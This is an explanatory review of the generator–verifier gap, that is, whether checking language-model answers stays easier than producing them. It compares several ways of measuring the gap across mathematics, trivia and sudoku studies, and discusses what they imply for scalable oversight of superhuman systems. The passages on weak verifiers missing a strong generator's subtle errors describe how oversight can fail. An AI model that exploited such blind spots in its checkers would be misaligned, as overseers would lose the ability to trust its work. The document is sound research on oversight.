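# Will checking AI work stay easier than producing it? Projecting the generator–verifier gap to superhuman systems

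## What is the generator–verifier gap, and which version of it is being projected?

The generator–verifier gap is the difference between how well a system produces answers and how well that system, or another checker, can tell good answers from bad. Researchers use the term mostly for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which often recognise a correct answer that they fail to give when asked. Two projects in AI depend on the gap. To train a model on its own output, developers need a way to pick out the part worth learning from. To supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, people need to judge work that they could not have done, a problem called scalable oversight. Both projects look easier if checking stays easier than doing, so several groups have measured the gap in existing models and tried to work out how it changes as models improve.

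Researchers have measured at least four different quantities under the name "generator–verifier gap", and a change that counts as progress on one can count as failure on another.

### Generators, verifiers and ground truth

A generator is whatever produces a candidate answer, whether a model or a person, and a verifier is whatever judges that answer. Someone solving a sudoku is a generator and might spend half an hour trying digits. A friend who checks the completed grid for repeated digits is a verifier and finishes in a minute. The solution at the back of the book is the ground truth, the independently known correct answer. With it, anyone can score both the solver's grid and the friend's verdict as right or wrong.

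The friend can make two kinds of mistake, rejecting a correct grid or accepting a faulty one, and a single score doesn't show which. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, therefore score verifiers on two rates. The acceptance rate (true positive rate) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the error-detection rate (true negative rate) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A verifier that accepts every answer has an acceptance rate of 100% but an error-detection rate of zero.

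In the usual setup for language models, one model attempts a question many times and a verifier chooses among the attempts. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, tested this on 86 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition in which every answer is an integer. GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, attempted each problem eight times. At least one attempt was correct on 54.7% of the problems, a share called the model's coverage, or pass@k (here k = 8). When the same model had to choose one of its eight attempts without outside help, which is called self-verification, it chose a correct one on only 41.9% of the problems.

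The verifier can be the model that produced the work, another model, a person, or a program that runs tests. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) even treats majority voting, which picks the most frequent final answer, as a verifier, although voting doesn't involve inspecting the reasoning behind the answers.

### Four quantities under one name

In its oldest sense, the gap is a difference in effort. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, though a layperson can quickly see whether it works. Complexity theorists study a related, formal gap in the class of problems called NP. A computer can check a proposed solution to one of these problems in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, but most theorists believe, without proof, that some of them can't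 be solved comparably fast. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) applies the idea to training models. When the function that scores answers is simpler than the function that writes them, a network may need fewer examples to learn the scoring function. The paper suggests this may explain why some training methods beat others, but adds complications for deep networks. Comparing effort alone leaves out accuracy, since a quick check can be unreliable.

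Selection gain brings accuracy in. It is the rise in accuracy when a verifier filters the generator's answers, compared with no filtering. An early version appeared in 2022, when Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured what they called the generator–discriminator gap, a name they credit to Alex Gray. They had a model write two answers, let a discriminator (a verifier, in the terms used here) choose the better one, and compared the chosen answer with an average one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the general definition that much later work has taken up:

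gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

Here f is the generator, g is the verifier, and J is the average score of a set of answers against the ground truth. "Reweighted" means that answers g scores highly count for more. In the simplest case, rejection sampling, answers that g scores below some threshold get zero weight and the rest get equal weight. If the gap is positive, the remaining answers are better on average than the original set, and training the generator on them should improve it. On a given prompt, the gap is positive whenever the weights correlate positively with correctness.

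A selection gain has a ceiling, and the ceiling drops as the generator improves. Song and colleagues point to a generator that is already right 99% of the time: no verifier can add more than one point, and the errors that remain are likely to be subtle ones. They therefore define a relative version as well. Relative selection gain divides the gain on each prompt by the improvement that was still possible there, and then averages over prompts:

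relative gap = average over prompts of (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) ÷ (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the generation–verification gap as missed headroom, which is coverage (the accuracy a perfect verifier would reach) minus the accuracy reached when the actual verifier picks one answer. The paper cites Song and colleagues for the term, but this quantity differs from selection gain, which is the accuracy of the chosen attempt minus that of an average attempt.

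Jain's figures illustrate both definitions. GPT-5.4-mini's missed headroom was 12.8 points (54.7 minus 41.9), and Jain reports that its choices recovered 36% of the improvement available from sampling. If that improvement is the difference between single-attempt accuracy and coverage, a single attempt was right about 35% of the time and the selection gain was about 7 points. The same experiment would then show a gap of about 7 points if the gap means selection gain, and nearly 13 if it means missed headroom.

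Missed headroom also depends heavily on how many attempts the experimenter allows. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the software problems in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark with a single attempt, and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. In programming, tests can pick out the attempt that works. Where no automatic check exists, the paper found that majority voting and reward models (models trained to score answers) stopped improving beyond several hundred attempts. The share of problems solved by at least one attempt can keep rising after that, so missed headroom grows even though neither the generator nor the verifier has changed.

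A large saving in resources from checking rather than producing, a large selection gain and a large relative selection gain all favour relying on verifiers, because in each case checking has something to add. Large missed headroom is a bad sign, because it means the right answer was available and the verifier did not select it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore want to shrink their gap, while someone who hopes to train a model on its own filtered output wants Song and colleagues' gap to stay open. A claim that "the gap is widening" is unclear unless it specifies which quantity is meant.

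Even when the gap is defined by cost, it can count against checking rather than in its favour, as Wei's asymmetry does. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model what they call the measurability gap, which is the share of tasks that AI agents can carry out for less than a human wage minus the share whose results people can afford to check. They expect this gap to widen and regard that as the central danger, since it leaves a growing body of work that is cheap to produce and too expensive to verify.

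### One prompt, two generators

Suppose a generator answers a single question correctly 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The verifier accepts 54 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, so 77.1% of the 70 accepted answers are right. The selection gain is 17.1 points. Since 40 points of improvement were possible, the relative gain is 43%.

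A stronger generator might be right 90% of the time. If the verifier accepts 95% of its correct answers and still rejects 60% of its wrong ones, then out of 1,000 answers it keeps 855 of the 900 right ones and 40 of the 100 wrong ones. That makes 95.5% of the kept answers right (855 out of 895). The gain has shrunk to 5.5 points, but only 10 points were available, so the relative gain has risen to 55%.

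| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before filtering | 60% | 90% |
| Acceptance rate for correct answers | 90% | 95% |
| Error-detection rate | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy after filtering | 77.1% | 95.5% |
| Selection gain | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
| Relative selection gain | 43% | 55% |
| Missed headroom, eight independent attempts | 22.8 points | 4.5 points |

The absolute gap closed while the relative gap widened. Missed headroom closed too, which in that case is an improvement. (With eight independent attempts either generator almost certainly gets the question right at least once, so coverage is close to 100% in both columns.)

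It would be natural to read the rise from 43% to 55% as a sign that the verifier got better. Mostly it did not. Write p for the generator's accuracy, a for the acceptance rate and e for the share of wrong answers that slip through. On a single prompt the relative gain is then

p(a − e) ÷ (pa + (1 − p)e)

and this rises with p when a and e stand still. Had the acceptance rate stayed at 90% for the stronger generator, the relative gain would still have reached 53%. About ten of the twelve points come from the generator alone. This matters for any projection, because Song and colleagues found that it was the relative gap, not the absolute one, that rose steadily with the computing power spent on training.

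The example also assumes that the error-detection rate stays at 60%, which is generous because Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. If the rate fell to 40% for the stronger generator, filtering would raise accuracy only to 93.4% and the relative gain would drop to 34%, so the gap would have narrowed in both senses. The relative gain breaks even at a detection rate of about 48%. Whether the relative gap widens or narrows can therefore depend on how fast errors become harder to detect.

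Some researchers compare the two abilities directly, without filtering. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, ask a model "What is the capital of France?" and, separately, whether Paris is the capital of France, and compare how well it does on each. They object that researchers write about "the" gap in quite different settings without a shared vocabulary, and they separate factual gaps (recall against recognition) from computational and aesthetic ones. A direct comparison can also conflict with the selection gain. On an even mix of right and wrong answers from the weaker generator, the verifier in the example judges 75% correctly, which is better than that generator's 60%. With the stronger generator, it judges 77.5% correctly, so by this measure it is well behind that generator's 90%. Filtering still helps, because it only requires a verifier that is more likely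 to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

### Three forecasts

Selection gain, relative selection gain and missed headroom all require ground truth, so researchers can compute them only on questions with known answers. Any claim about the gap on work that no person can do or confirm is therefore a projection from easier cases. The gap also depends on who the verifier is. In Song and colleagues' formula, self-improvement concerns gap(f, f), where a model checks itself and both sides improve together. Oversight concerns gap(f, g), where g is a person or a weaker system that may hardly improve at all, so the two gaps can move in opposite directions.

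There are three forecasts, each best read as a claim about the size of the selection gain relative to the remaining room for improvement, and about the resources needed to obtain that gain.

One possibility is that the gap widens as models grow, as the rise in relative gain with training compute might suggest. Models could then keep turning their own filtered output into better training data with little outside help. Overseers could supervise systems well beyond their own ability, provided that verification's advantage holds even when the verifier is weaker than the generator.

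Another possibility is that the gap closes because strong generators' errors become too subtle for any available verifier to catch. Self-improvement would then stall, since answers filtered by a verifier would be no better than unfiltered ones. Human overseers would approve work because it looked right.

The last forecast is that the gap will vary by task. Saunders and colleagues concluded in 2022 that gaps are task-specific, and Wei predicts a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much stronger wherever answers are easy to verify. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) looks for verifiers that are accurate, efficient, and hard to fool even for a generator trained against them. It finds them only where formal rules determine whether an answer is correct, namely in mathematical proof checkers, running programs, and games. On this forecast, self-improvement would advance quickly in those fields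 and lag in others. Oversight would be dependable in the same fields and weakest in areas such as policy advice or long-range research planning, where a mistake may take years to show.

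## What do the measurements show as models become more capable?

Larger or better-trained models are usually better at both producing and checking answers, so whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on which ability improves faster. In some experiments, each model checks its own answers, which is the case that matters for self-improvement. In others, researchers hold either the generator or the verifier fixed while the other improves. A fixed verifier checking increasingly strong generators is closer to human oversight.

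### Models that check their own answers

Saunders and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure how generation and discrimination change as models grow. They also measured critique, the ability to explain what is wrong with an answer. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of summaries. On most tasks they were also better at criticising their own output, even though that output was harder to criticise. Critique still seemed to lag behind discrimination, because even large models had relevant knowledge that they did not express.

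Song and colleagues claim that the gap grows with scale. They tested base models, which are trained to predict text but not tuned to follow instructions, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. The questions came from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (1,320 grade-school word problems) and MATH (5,000 harder competition problems). Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once.

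The researchers tried several ways of judging answers. In the multiple-choice method, the model labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the answer's score is the probability the model assigns to "Correct". In the chain-of-thought methods, the model writes out its reasoning before giving either a mark from 1 to 10 or a yes or no. In the tournament method, the model compares answers in pairs, and the winners advance.

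When models gave marks out of ten, the relative selection gain rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, the amount of calculation spent on a model's initial training. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relationship is a straight line, which would mean that every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount, with a different slope for each model family. The absolute gain showed no such trend. Their GSM8K results for the Qwen-1.5 family, all in percentage points except the model size and the relative gain (a percentage), show both patterns:

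| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy before filtering | Gain, marks out of ten | Relative gain, marks out of ten | Gain, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| 1.8 | 32.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 53.2 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 14 | 63.9 | 1.7 | 8.0 | −5.6 |
| 32 | 70.3 | 1.8 | 8.4 | −2.0 |
| 72 | 74.6 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 4.8 |

(The marks columns keep answers that scored at least 8. The multiple-choice column keeps the top fifth of answers to each question.)

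The relative gain rises from zero to 15%, with a dip at 7 billion parameters. The multiple-choice column has no pattern. Filtering helped the 7-billion model by more than seven points and hurt the 14-billion model by nearly six. Whether the trend appears therefore depends on how the question is put to the model.

As in the worked example of two generators, much of the rise in relative gain comes from the generator's own accuracy. Between the 4-billion and 72-billion models, the absolute gain grew only from 2.1 to 2.5 points, while the room for improvement halved from about 50 points to 25. The verifier also improved, but much less than the doubled relative gain suggests. If the whole benchmark is treated as one question, a verifier no better than the 4-billion model at telling right answers from wrong would have added about 1.6 points to the 72-billion model's accuracy, compared with the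 actual 2.5. All the models also marked their own answers generously, most often giving them a 10.

Song and colleagues report that small models cannot improve themselves this way. Their examples are Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2 at 0.5 billion parameters and Llama-2 at 7 billion, which they say had gains of zero or below under nearly every method. Their detailed GSM8K results support this only for Qwen-1.5. Qwen-2 gained accuracy in seven of the eight settings, by up to 4.6 points, and Llama-2 never lost accuracy. All three models gained less than one point when they had to reason before judging.

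A test on another small model also came out negative. *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* tested whether the 1.5-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 could recognise valid reasoning better than it could write it, using 51 AIME problems that the model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts each. The model met none of the success criteria, which had been fixed in advance.

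The larger doubt is whether the trend holds for the models people actually use, which have all had further training after the base stage. When Song and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on tuned versions, the trend disappeared in Qwen-1.5-Chat and Qwen-2.5-Instruct but survived in Llama-2-Chat, a result based on three models. They had expected noisier results, partly because developers of some recent models had already included a round of self-improvement in the tuning, which may have left little further gain.

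Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied tuned models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, from sudoku to factual questions. They measured verifier gain, which is the selection gain a generator would get if it kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. Models gained least when they checked their own work, and the more accurate models gained no more from self-checking than the others. The two strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing.

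Lu and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek and Qwen3 families already check their work while producing it. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check helps less if the model has already discarded the errors it can recognise. The phrase counts are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because the four families differ in many other ways. If it is right, a small selection gain can reflect checking the model did while answering, so it is a poor measure of how well the model can check.

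Comparisons of models before and after reasoning training show the same pattern. In Qwen3, this training raised accuracy by 35.4% on average, but it also made the models more likely to accept their own wrong answers, and the gain from self-verification fell. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked both abilities during training and found that better generation did not bring a corresponding improvement in self-verification, even on the same task. Whether the two abilities improve together therefore depends on what the training rewards.

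### Right answers that the verifier does not pick

In a study of two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini-3.5-flash, Jain found that missed headroom "widens with capability". Missed headroom is the improvement that sampling made possible but the model did not recover. The stronger generator missed more points of improvement. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of the possible improvement, and GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36%.

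Those percentages complicate the claim. Gemini-3.5-flash missed 57% of the gain available from sampling, so its missed headroom is larger than GPT-5.4-mini's 12.8 points only if more than about 22.5 points were available. In that case, Gemini-3.5-flash missed more headroom but also recovered a larger share of its available gain, so the two measures give different rankings of how well the models judge their own work. If GPT-5.4-mini missed more headroom, it did worse on both measures. Either way, "widens with capability" rests on one comparison between two models on 86 problems, and GPT-5.4-mini's 12.8 points amount to 11 of those problems.

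*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) gives a similar breakdown for two larger models, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.2. A verifier compared candidate answers in pairs. The paper separates problems with no correct candidate from those where a correct candidate was available but lost, which are the missed headroom. The tests include the AIME, the harder HMMT (Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament) and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by specialists. The last column below is the chosen share divided by coverage.

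| Test | Generator | Correct answer chosen | No correct answer in the pool | Missed headroom | Chosen when available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| AIME | GPT-5.2 | 85.3% | 13.3% | 1.3% | 98% |
| HMMT | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 59.1% | 34.4% | 6.5% | 90% |
| HMMT | GPT-5.2 | 41.9% | 57.0% | 1.1% | 97% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 52.0% | 34.3% | 13.7% | 79% |
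| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 72.0% | 12.7% | 55% |

Gemini-3.1-Pro is a stronger generator than GPT-5.2 on all three tests. On HMMT, it also has the larger missed headroom, and the verifier chose less reliably among its answers, which fits Jain's claim. The percentages would fit a set of 93 problems, and if so, the difference is six problems against one. On Humanity's Last Exam, its missed headroom is larger by only one point, but the verifier found its correct answers 79% of the time, against 55% for GPT-5.2. On the AIME, Gemini-3.1-Pro makes almost no errors, so there is little left to measure.

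In every row of the table, the generator failed to produce any correct answer more often than the verifier failed to choose a correct answer when there was one. A perfect verifier would have added less than 14 points in each row. For these models, at least with the number of attempts allowed, generation limited performance more than verification did.

Using more computation for checking does not necessarily close the remaining gap to perfect selection. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a downloadable model from OpenAI. Two existing methods for choosing among the model's own programs levelled off as the computing budget rose, regardless of the number of candidates. On the 2025 HMMT problems, a significant gap to perfect selection remained. The selection method mattered, however, since one method peaked 8 percentage points higher than another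 on HMMT with the same model and the same 128 candidates.

The amount of missed headroom is also a poor guide to how much a verifier will help. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) measured headroom on video questions as the distance between majority voting and perfect selection, and found that it was only weakly related to the verifier's advantage over voting. On one benchmark with about 11 points of headroom, the verifier beat voting by 9.4 points. On another, where voting already reached 91%, the verifier did 3.3 points worse than voting. Large headroom shows that the pool contains correct answers that voting misses, but whether a verifier can find them depends on what the wrong answers look like.

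### Checking and solving compared directly

Final answers in competition mathematics are often numbers, which are easy to score, but scoring them doesn't check the reasoning. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had the reasoning graded step by step. They gave 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of them requiring proofs or other open-ended solutions, to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians then spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in the 200 solutions that the researchers kept. They counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake, and by this strict standard 58% of the steps were correct. Every step was correct in only 4 of the 72 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator.

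Each model then judged the steps of its own solutions. For each solution, the researchers compared the share of steps the model got right with the share it judged the same way the mathematicians did. The second share was higher for all three models, except on a few problems. Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying tends to be easier than generating, and that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the generators they check.

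The test behind that conclusion is easy to pass. A verifier that accepted every step would agree with the mathematicians only on the correct steps, so it would match the generator's score without checking anything. The gap is positive if the verifier rejects more wrong steps than right ones, which Claude Sonnet 4 could do even though it labelled the great majority of steps "correct". The result shows that all three models could find some faults in their own proofs, but not that they could find most of them.

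Other direct comparisons have found no consistent advantage for verification. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* finds that models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks, across multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. The models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors inserted into nearly correct work. Explicit grading criteria helped. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* found that models were not reliably better at choosing among their own earlier answers than at answering in the first place.

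A result from web research looks better for verification. *FineVerify* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini answered 45.0% of the questions in one search benchmark correctly on a single attempt. When its pool of attempts included at least one correct answer, the same model chose a correct one 80.3% of the time by checking the answers in fine detail. The paper takes this as evidence that a model can be weak at generating answers without being weak at checking them. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 45.0% includes questions that the model never answered correctly and the 80.3% leaves them out. For example, if the pool held a correct answer for 70% of the questions, a random attempt at one of those questions would be right about 64% of the time, and choosing would add 16 points instead of 35.

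### Stronger generators, stronger verifiers

A stronger model makes different mistakes and is also better at finding them, so self-verification mixes two effects. To separate them, Song and colleagues paired every model in the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families with the others in its family. For a given generator, the selection gain grew as the verifier became larger, but it shrank for a given verifier as the generator became larger. When a small model checked a larger one, filtering did not always improve the answers and could even make them worse.

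A shrinking gain could simply mean that a better generator leaves fewer errors to remove, so Zhou and colleagues measured how well verifiers detect errors. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 14 open models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. Each of the 15 models acted as both generator and verifier on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language. To keep the comparison of error detection fair, they used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong answer from each generator per problem.

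Stronger generators' errors were much harder to catch. As the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of wrong math answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The acceptance rate for correct answers was high throughout and rose slightly with stronger generators. If a generator is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts every correct answer, filtering would raise accuracy to 92.6% when the verifier catches 68% of wrong answers, but only to 82.8% when it catches 17%.

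Zhou and colleagues' examples suggest why verifiers miss more of the errors that strong generators make. Weak generators contradict themselves, which a verifier can notice. Strong generators tend to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution reads well. Faulty answer keys might also contribute. A strong generator makes fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of its supposed errors may be correct answers that the key marks wrong, and a verifier would be right to accept those.

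On harder problems, verifiers rejected more correct answers but did not consistently catch more or fewer wrong ones. The extra rejections probably happen because a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares answers, so when its own solution is wrong, it rejects a correct one. Zhou and colleagues separately tested two reasoning models as verifiers. These also caught fewer errors from stronger generators, but unlike the other verifiers, they caught more errors on easier problems.

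A verifier can narrow the gap between a weak generator and a strong one. On math problems of low to moderate difficulty, Google's Gemma2-27B outscored the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points. Filtering raised scores most for weak to mid-level generators and less for the strongest ones, whose remaining errors GPT-4o mostly accepted.

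For problems of medium difficulty, the verifier's balanced accuracy rose in step with its own ability to solve problems. Balanced accuracy is the average of the acceptance rate and the error-detection rate, so guessing gives 0.5. For hard mathematics problems, it rose a little and then levelled off near 0.65, however strong the verifier. On these problems, using GPT-4o as the verifier helped hardly more than using Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model.

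Pandit and colleagues found a wider spread when they tested 29 verifiers on the olympiad solutions in their benchmark. Their published averages imply that GPT-5 accepted about 94% of correct steps and caught about 79% of wrong ones, while Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught about 10% of wrong ones. The weaker verifiers failed by approving nearly everything, and the ranking of verifiers roughly followed their ability to solve hard mathematics. This fits poorly with the suggestion that verifiers can be much weaker than generators. The benchmark also contains an exception to the rule that stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch. GPT-5 wrote more flawless solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both models had more trouble catching Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors.

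A verifier's usefulness also depends on how closely it resembles the generator. Lu and colleagues found that stronger models gained less from checking their own answers but added more when checking answers from other model families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often the verifier accepted wrong answers. A different model of equal strength can therefore catch errors that a model would miss in its own work.

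Jain also tested outside verifiers and found that a stronger model from the other family raised selection accuracy by 3.5 points over self-selection, while a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points. Jain concludes that an outside verifier helps only if it is at least as capable as the generator. The direction of these changes agrees with the results of Song and colleagues' pairings, but on 86 problems they amount to three problems gained and two lost, which is too few to locate a threshold.

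### Real conflicts and differences of definition

Song and colleagues and Jain both report a gap that widens as models become more capable, but their findings mean nearly opposite things. Song and colleagues find that filtering removes a growing share of the errors, while Jain finds that a growing number of correct answers go unchosen. Both can be true of the same model, because a stronger generator may produce correct answers to many more problems while its verifier improves too slowly to find them all.

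Song and colleagues disagree with Lu and colleagues partly because the two groups measured different quantities. Lu and colleagues note that their results seem to contradict the earlier scaling trend, and point to the older models it was based on. But Song and colleagues found that trend in the relative gain, which is the gain divided by the remaining room for improvement. Lu and colleagues measured the absolute gain, for which Song and colleagues found no trend either. The results still conflict for reasoning models. Qwen3 and DeepSeek are stronger than the older families but gain less from checking themselves, which is the reverse of what the trend would predict. Their absolute gains are close to zero, so their relative gains are too, unless hardly any room for improvement is left.

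The direct comparisons are harder to reconcile because they require different levels of accuracy from the verifier. On the olympiad proofs, a verifier only needs to do better than approving every step, and the generators got a little over half of the steps right. On a benchmark where a model already solves 90% of the problems, a verifier given equal numbers of right and wrong answers must judge more than 90% of them correctly to beat the solver. The same model could pass one test and fail the other, so *Hard2Verify* and *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* need not disagree about what models can do, although their headline conclusions are opposites.

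The evidence conflicts more seriously over whether a stronger verifier helps on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues conclude from the plateau near 0.65 that scaling up verifiers cannot overcome the difficulty. Pandit and colleagues asked verifiers to tell flawless olympiad solutions from flawed ones. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which Zhou and colleagues also tested, did poorly on this task too, with balanced accuracies of 57% and 61%. But Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model in reasoning mode, reached 78%, and GPT-5 reached 90%. The plateau therefore looks like a limit of the mostly non-reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues tested, rather than of hard problems in general. However, GPT-5 had solved some of these olympiad problems itself, so its score doesn't show whether accuracy levels off again on problems it cannot solve.

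## On which tasks is checking easier than doing?

Most measurements of how well models check answers come from mathematics, and an advantage for checking there may not carry over to other work. People who expect it to carry over usually cite complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires.

### From complexity theory to sudoku

A computer can quickly check whether a set of true or false values makes a logical formula true by putting the values into the formula and working out the result. Finding such values for a formula with n variables can take up to 2ⁿ tries if no better method exists, as the University at Buffalo lecture notes *NP-Completeness and the Sweep of Complexity Theory* explain. With 50 variables, that is about a quadrillion tries. This problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most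 theorists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly.

Complexity theory has limited bearing on language models. It describes how effort grows as problems get larger, so it implies nothing about a puzzle of fixed size. It also assumes a checker that follows its instructions without error, and a language model may not.

Song and colleagues tested the argument on 288 sudoku puzzles with 4-by-4 grids. For grids of unlimited size, solving sudoku is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. A completed 4-by-4 grid has only twelve rows, columns and blocks to check. For comparison, the researchers used 3,610 trivia questions from a dataset called Natural Questions, where they expected checking to be no easier than answering. The results for the Qwen-2 family, in percentage points apart from the model size, were:

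| Parameters (billions) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku selection gain | Trivia accuracy | Trivia selection gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 6.5 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 29.1 | 0.8 |
| 72 | 8.8 | 17.0 | 41.5 | 0.3 |

Filtering raised the largest model's accuracy on sudoku from 8.8% to 25.8%, a much bigger gain than any model made on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. The largest Qwen-1.5 and Llama-3.1 models also improved, but smaller models did not.

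Part of the reason is that the small models produced few correct grids. Even the verifier in the earlier worked example, which accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones, would raise the 7-billion-parameter model only from 2.1% to 4.6%. The model did worse than that verifier. On a rough calculation that treats all the puzzles as one question, it kept correct and faulty grids about equally often, while the 72-billion-parameter model kept correct grids 3.6 times as often as faulty ones.

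Song and colleagues suggest that checking a sudoku still takes some reasoning and planning, and that most models' training data includes examples of people checking mathematics but not sudoku. They describe this as an explanation after the fact, but it fits the small size of the puzzles. Only 288 completed 4-by-4 grids obey the rules, so a simple program can solve any of these puzzles by trying them all, without the enormous searches that complexity theory studies. The experiment measured whether a model could apply a few rules reliably, which depends on the model as well as on the task.

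### Recognising a fact and recalling it

On trivia questions, checking seems to be no easier than answering. Models of every size answered some questions correctly, yet filtering added less than one point. Song and colleagues reason that a model can answer such a question only if it has learned the fact, and that judging an answer requires the same knowledge.

Davidson and colleagues found that eight open models all learned to verify new facts before they could state them. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease, and trained the models on ten differently worded sentences about each. After each pass through the data, they tested whether the model could state the fact, confirm it, and reject a false version. At one stage, a model could judge answers well above chance but hardly ever produce one. The gap usually closed with more training, although one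 of the smallest models, Phi-4 Mini, still had a gap at the end.

When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, but recognition declined slowly and then held steady. After being trained on a new answer to a question, the models output that answer but marked both it and the old one as correct. A model can therefore still recognize facts it no longer recalls, yet also accept answers that are out of date.

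A similar pattern appeared in commercial models asked about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers between 2002 and 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If two people claimed different scores and one was right, the model would accept only the right claim 70% of the time and only the wrong claim about 2% of the time. Otherwise, it would accept both or neither.

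To reconcile their findings with the trivia result, Davidson and colleagues propose that benchmark questions concern facts that appeared often enough in training for both abilities to catch up. This can only be part of the explanation, because the largest Qwen-2 model still got 59% of the trivia questions wrong. The explanation works if most of the questions it missed concerned facts it knew too little about even to recognise.

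The source of the candidate answers matters more. Davidson and colleagues gave models answers to judge, while Song and colleagues had each model judge its own. A model that can recognise a fact but not recall it will rarely include the right answer among its own attempts, so even a perfect filter will usually have no right answer to select. A mistaken belief can also lead a model to give a wrong answer and then approve it. So a model may be able to judge which of two people is right and still gain nothing from checking its own answers.

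The methods also differed. On trivia, Song and colleagues reported only the multiple-choice method, which involves no written reasoning and had given erratic results in mathematics. Davidson and colleagues used tuned models and told them to reason before judging. Separating these explanations would require an experiment in which models filter their own answers about facts they have only partly learned, which Davidson and colleagues leave to later work.

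### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's replies

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that checking is not always easier than doing. The complexity class NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so he thinks the gap between checking and solving them is weak evidence about problems that weren't selected for that property.

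His counterexample is the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Several readers objected that this compares unequal tasks, because the writer can choose one easy program while the checker has to handle all of them. One of them offered a better example. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but a person given only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Checking becomes easy if the writer also supplies the primes, so the difficulty of checking an answer depends partly on the evidence that comes with it.

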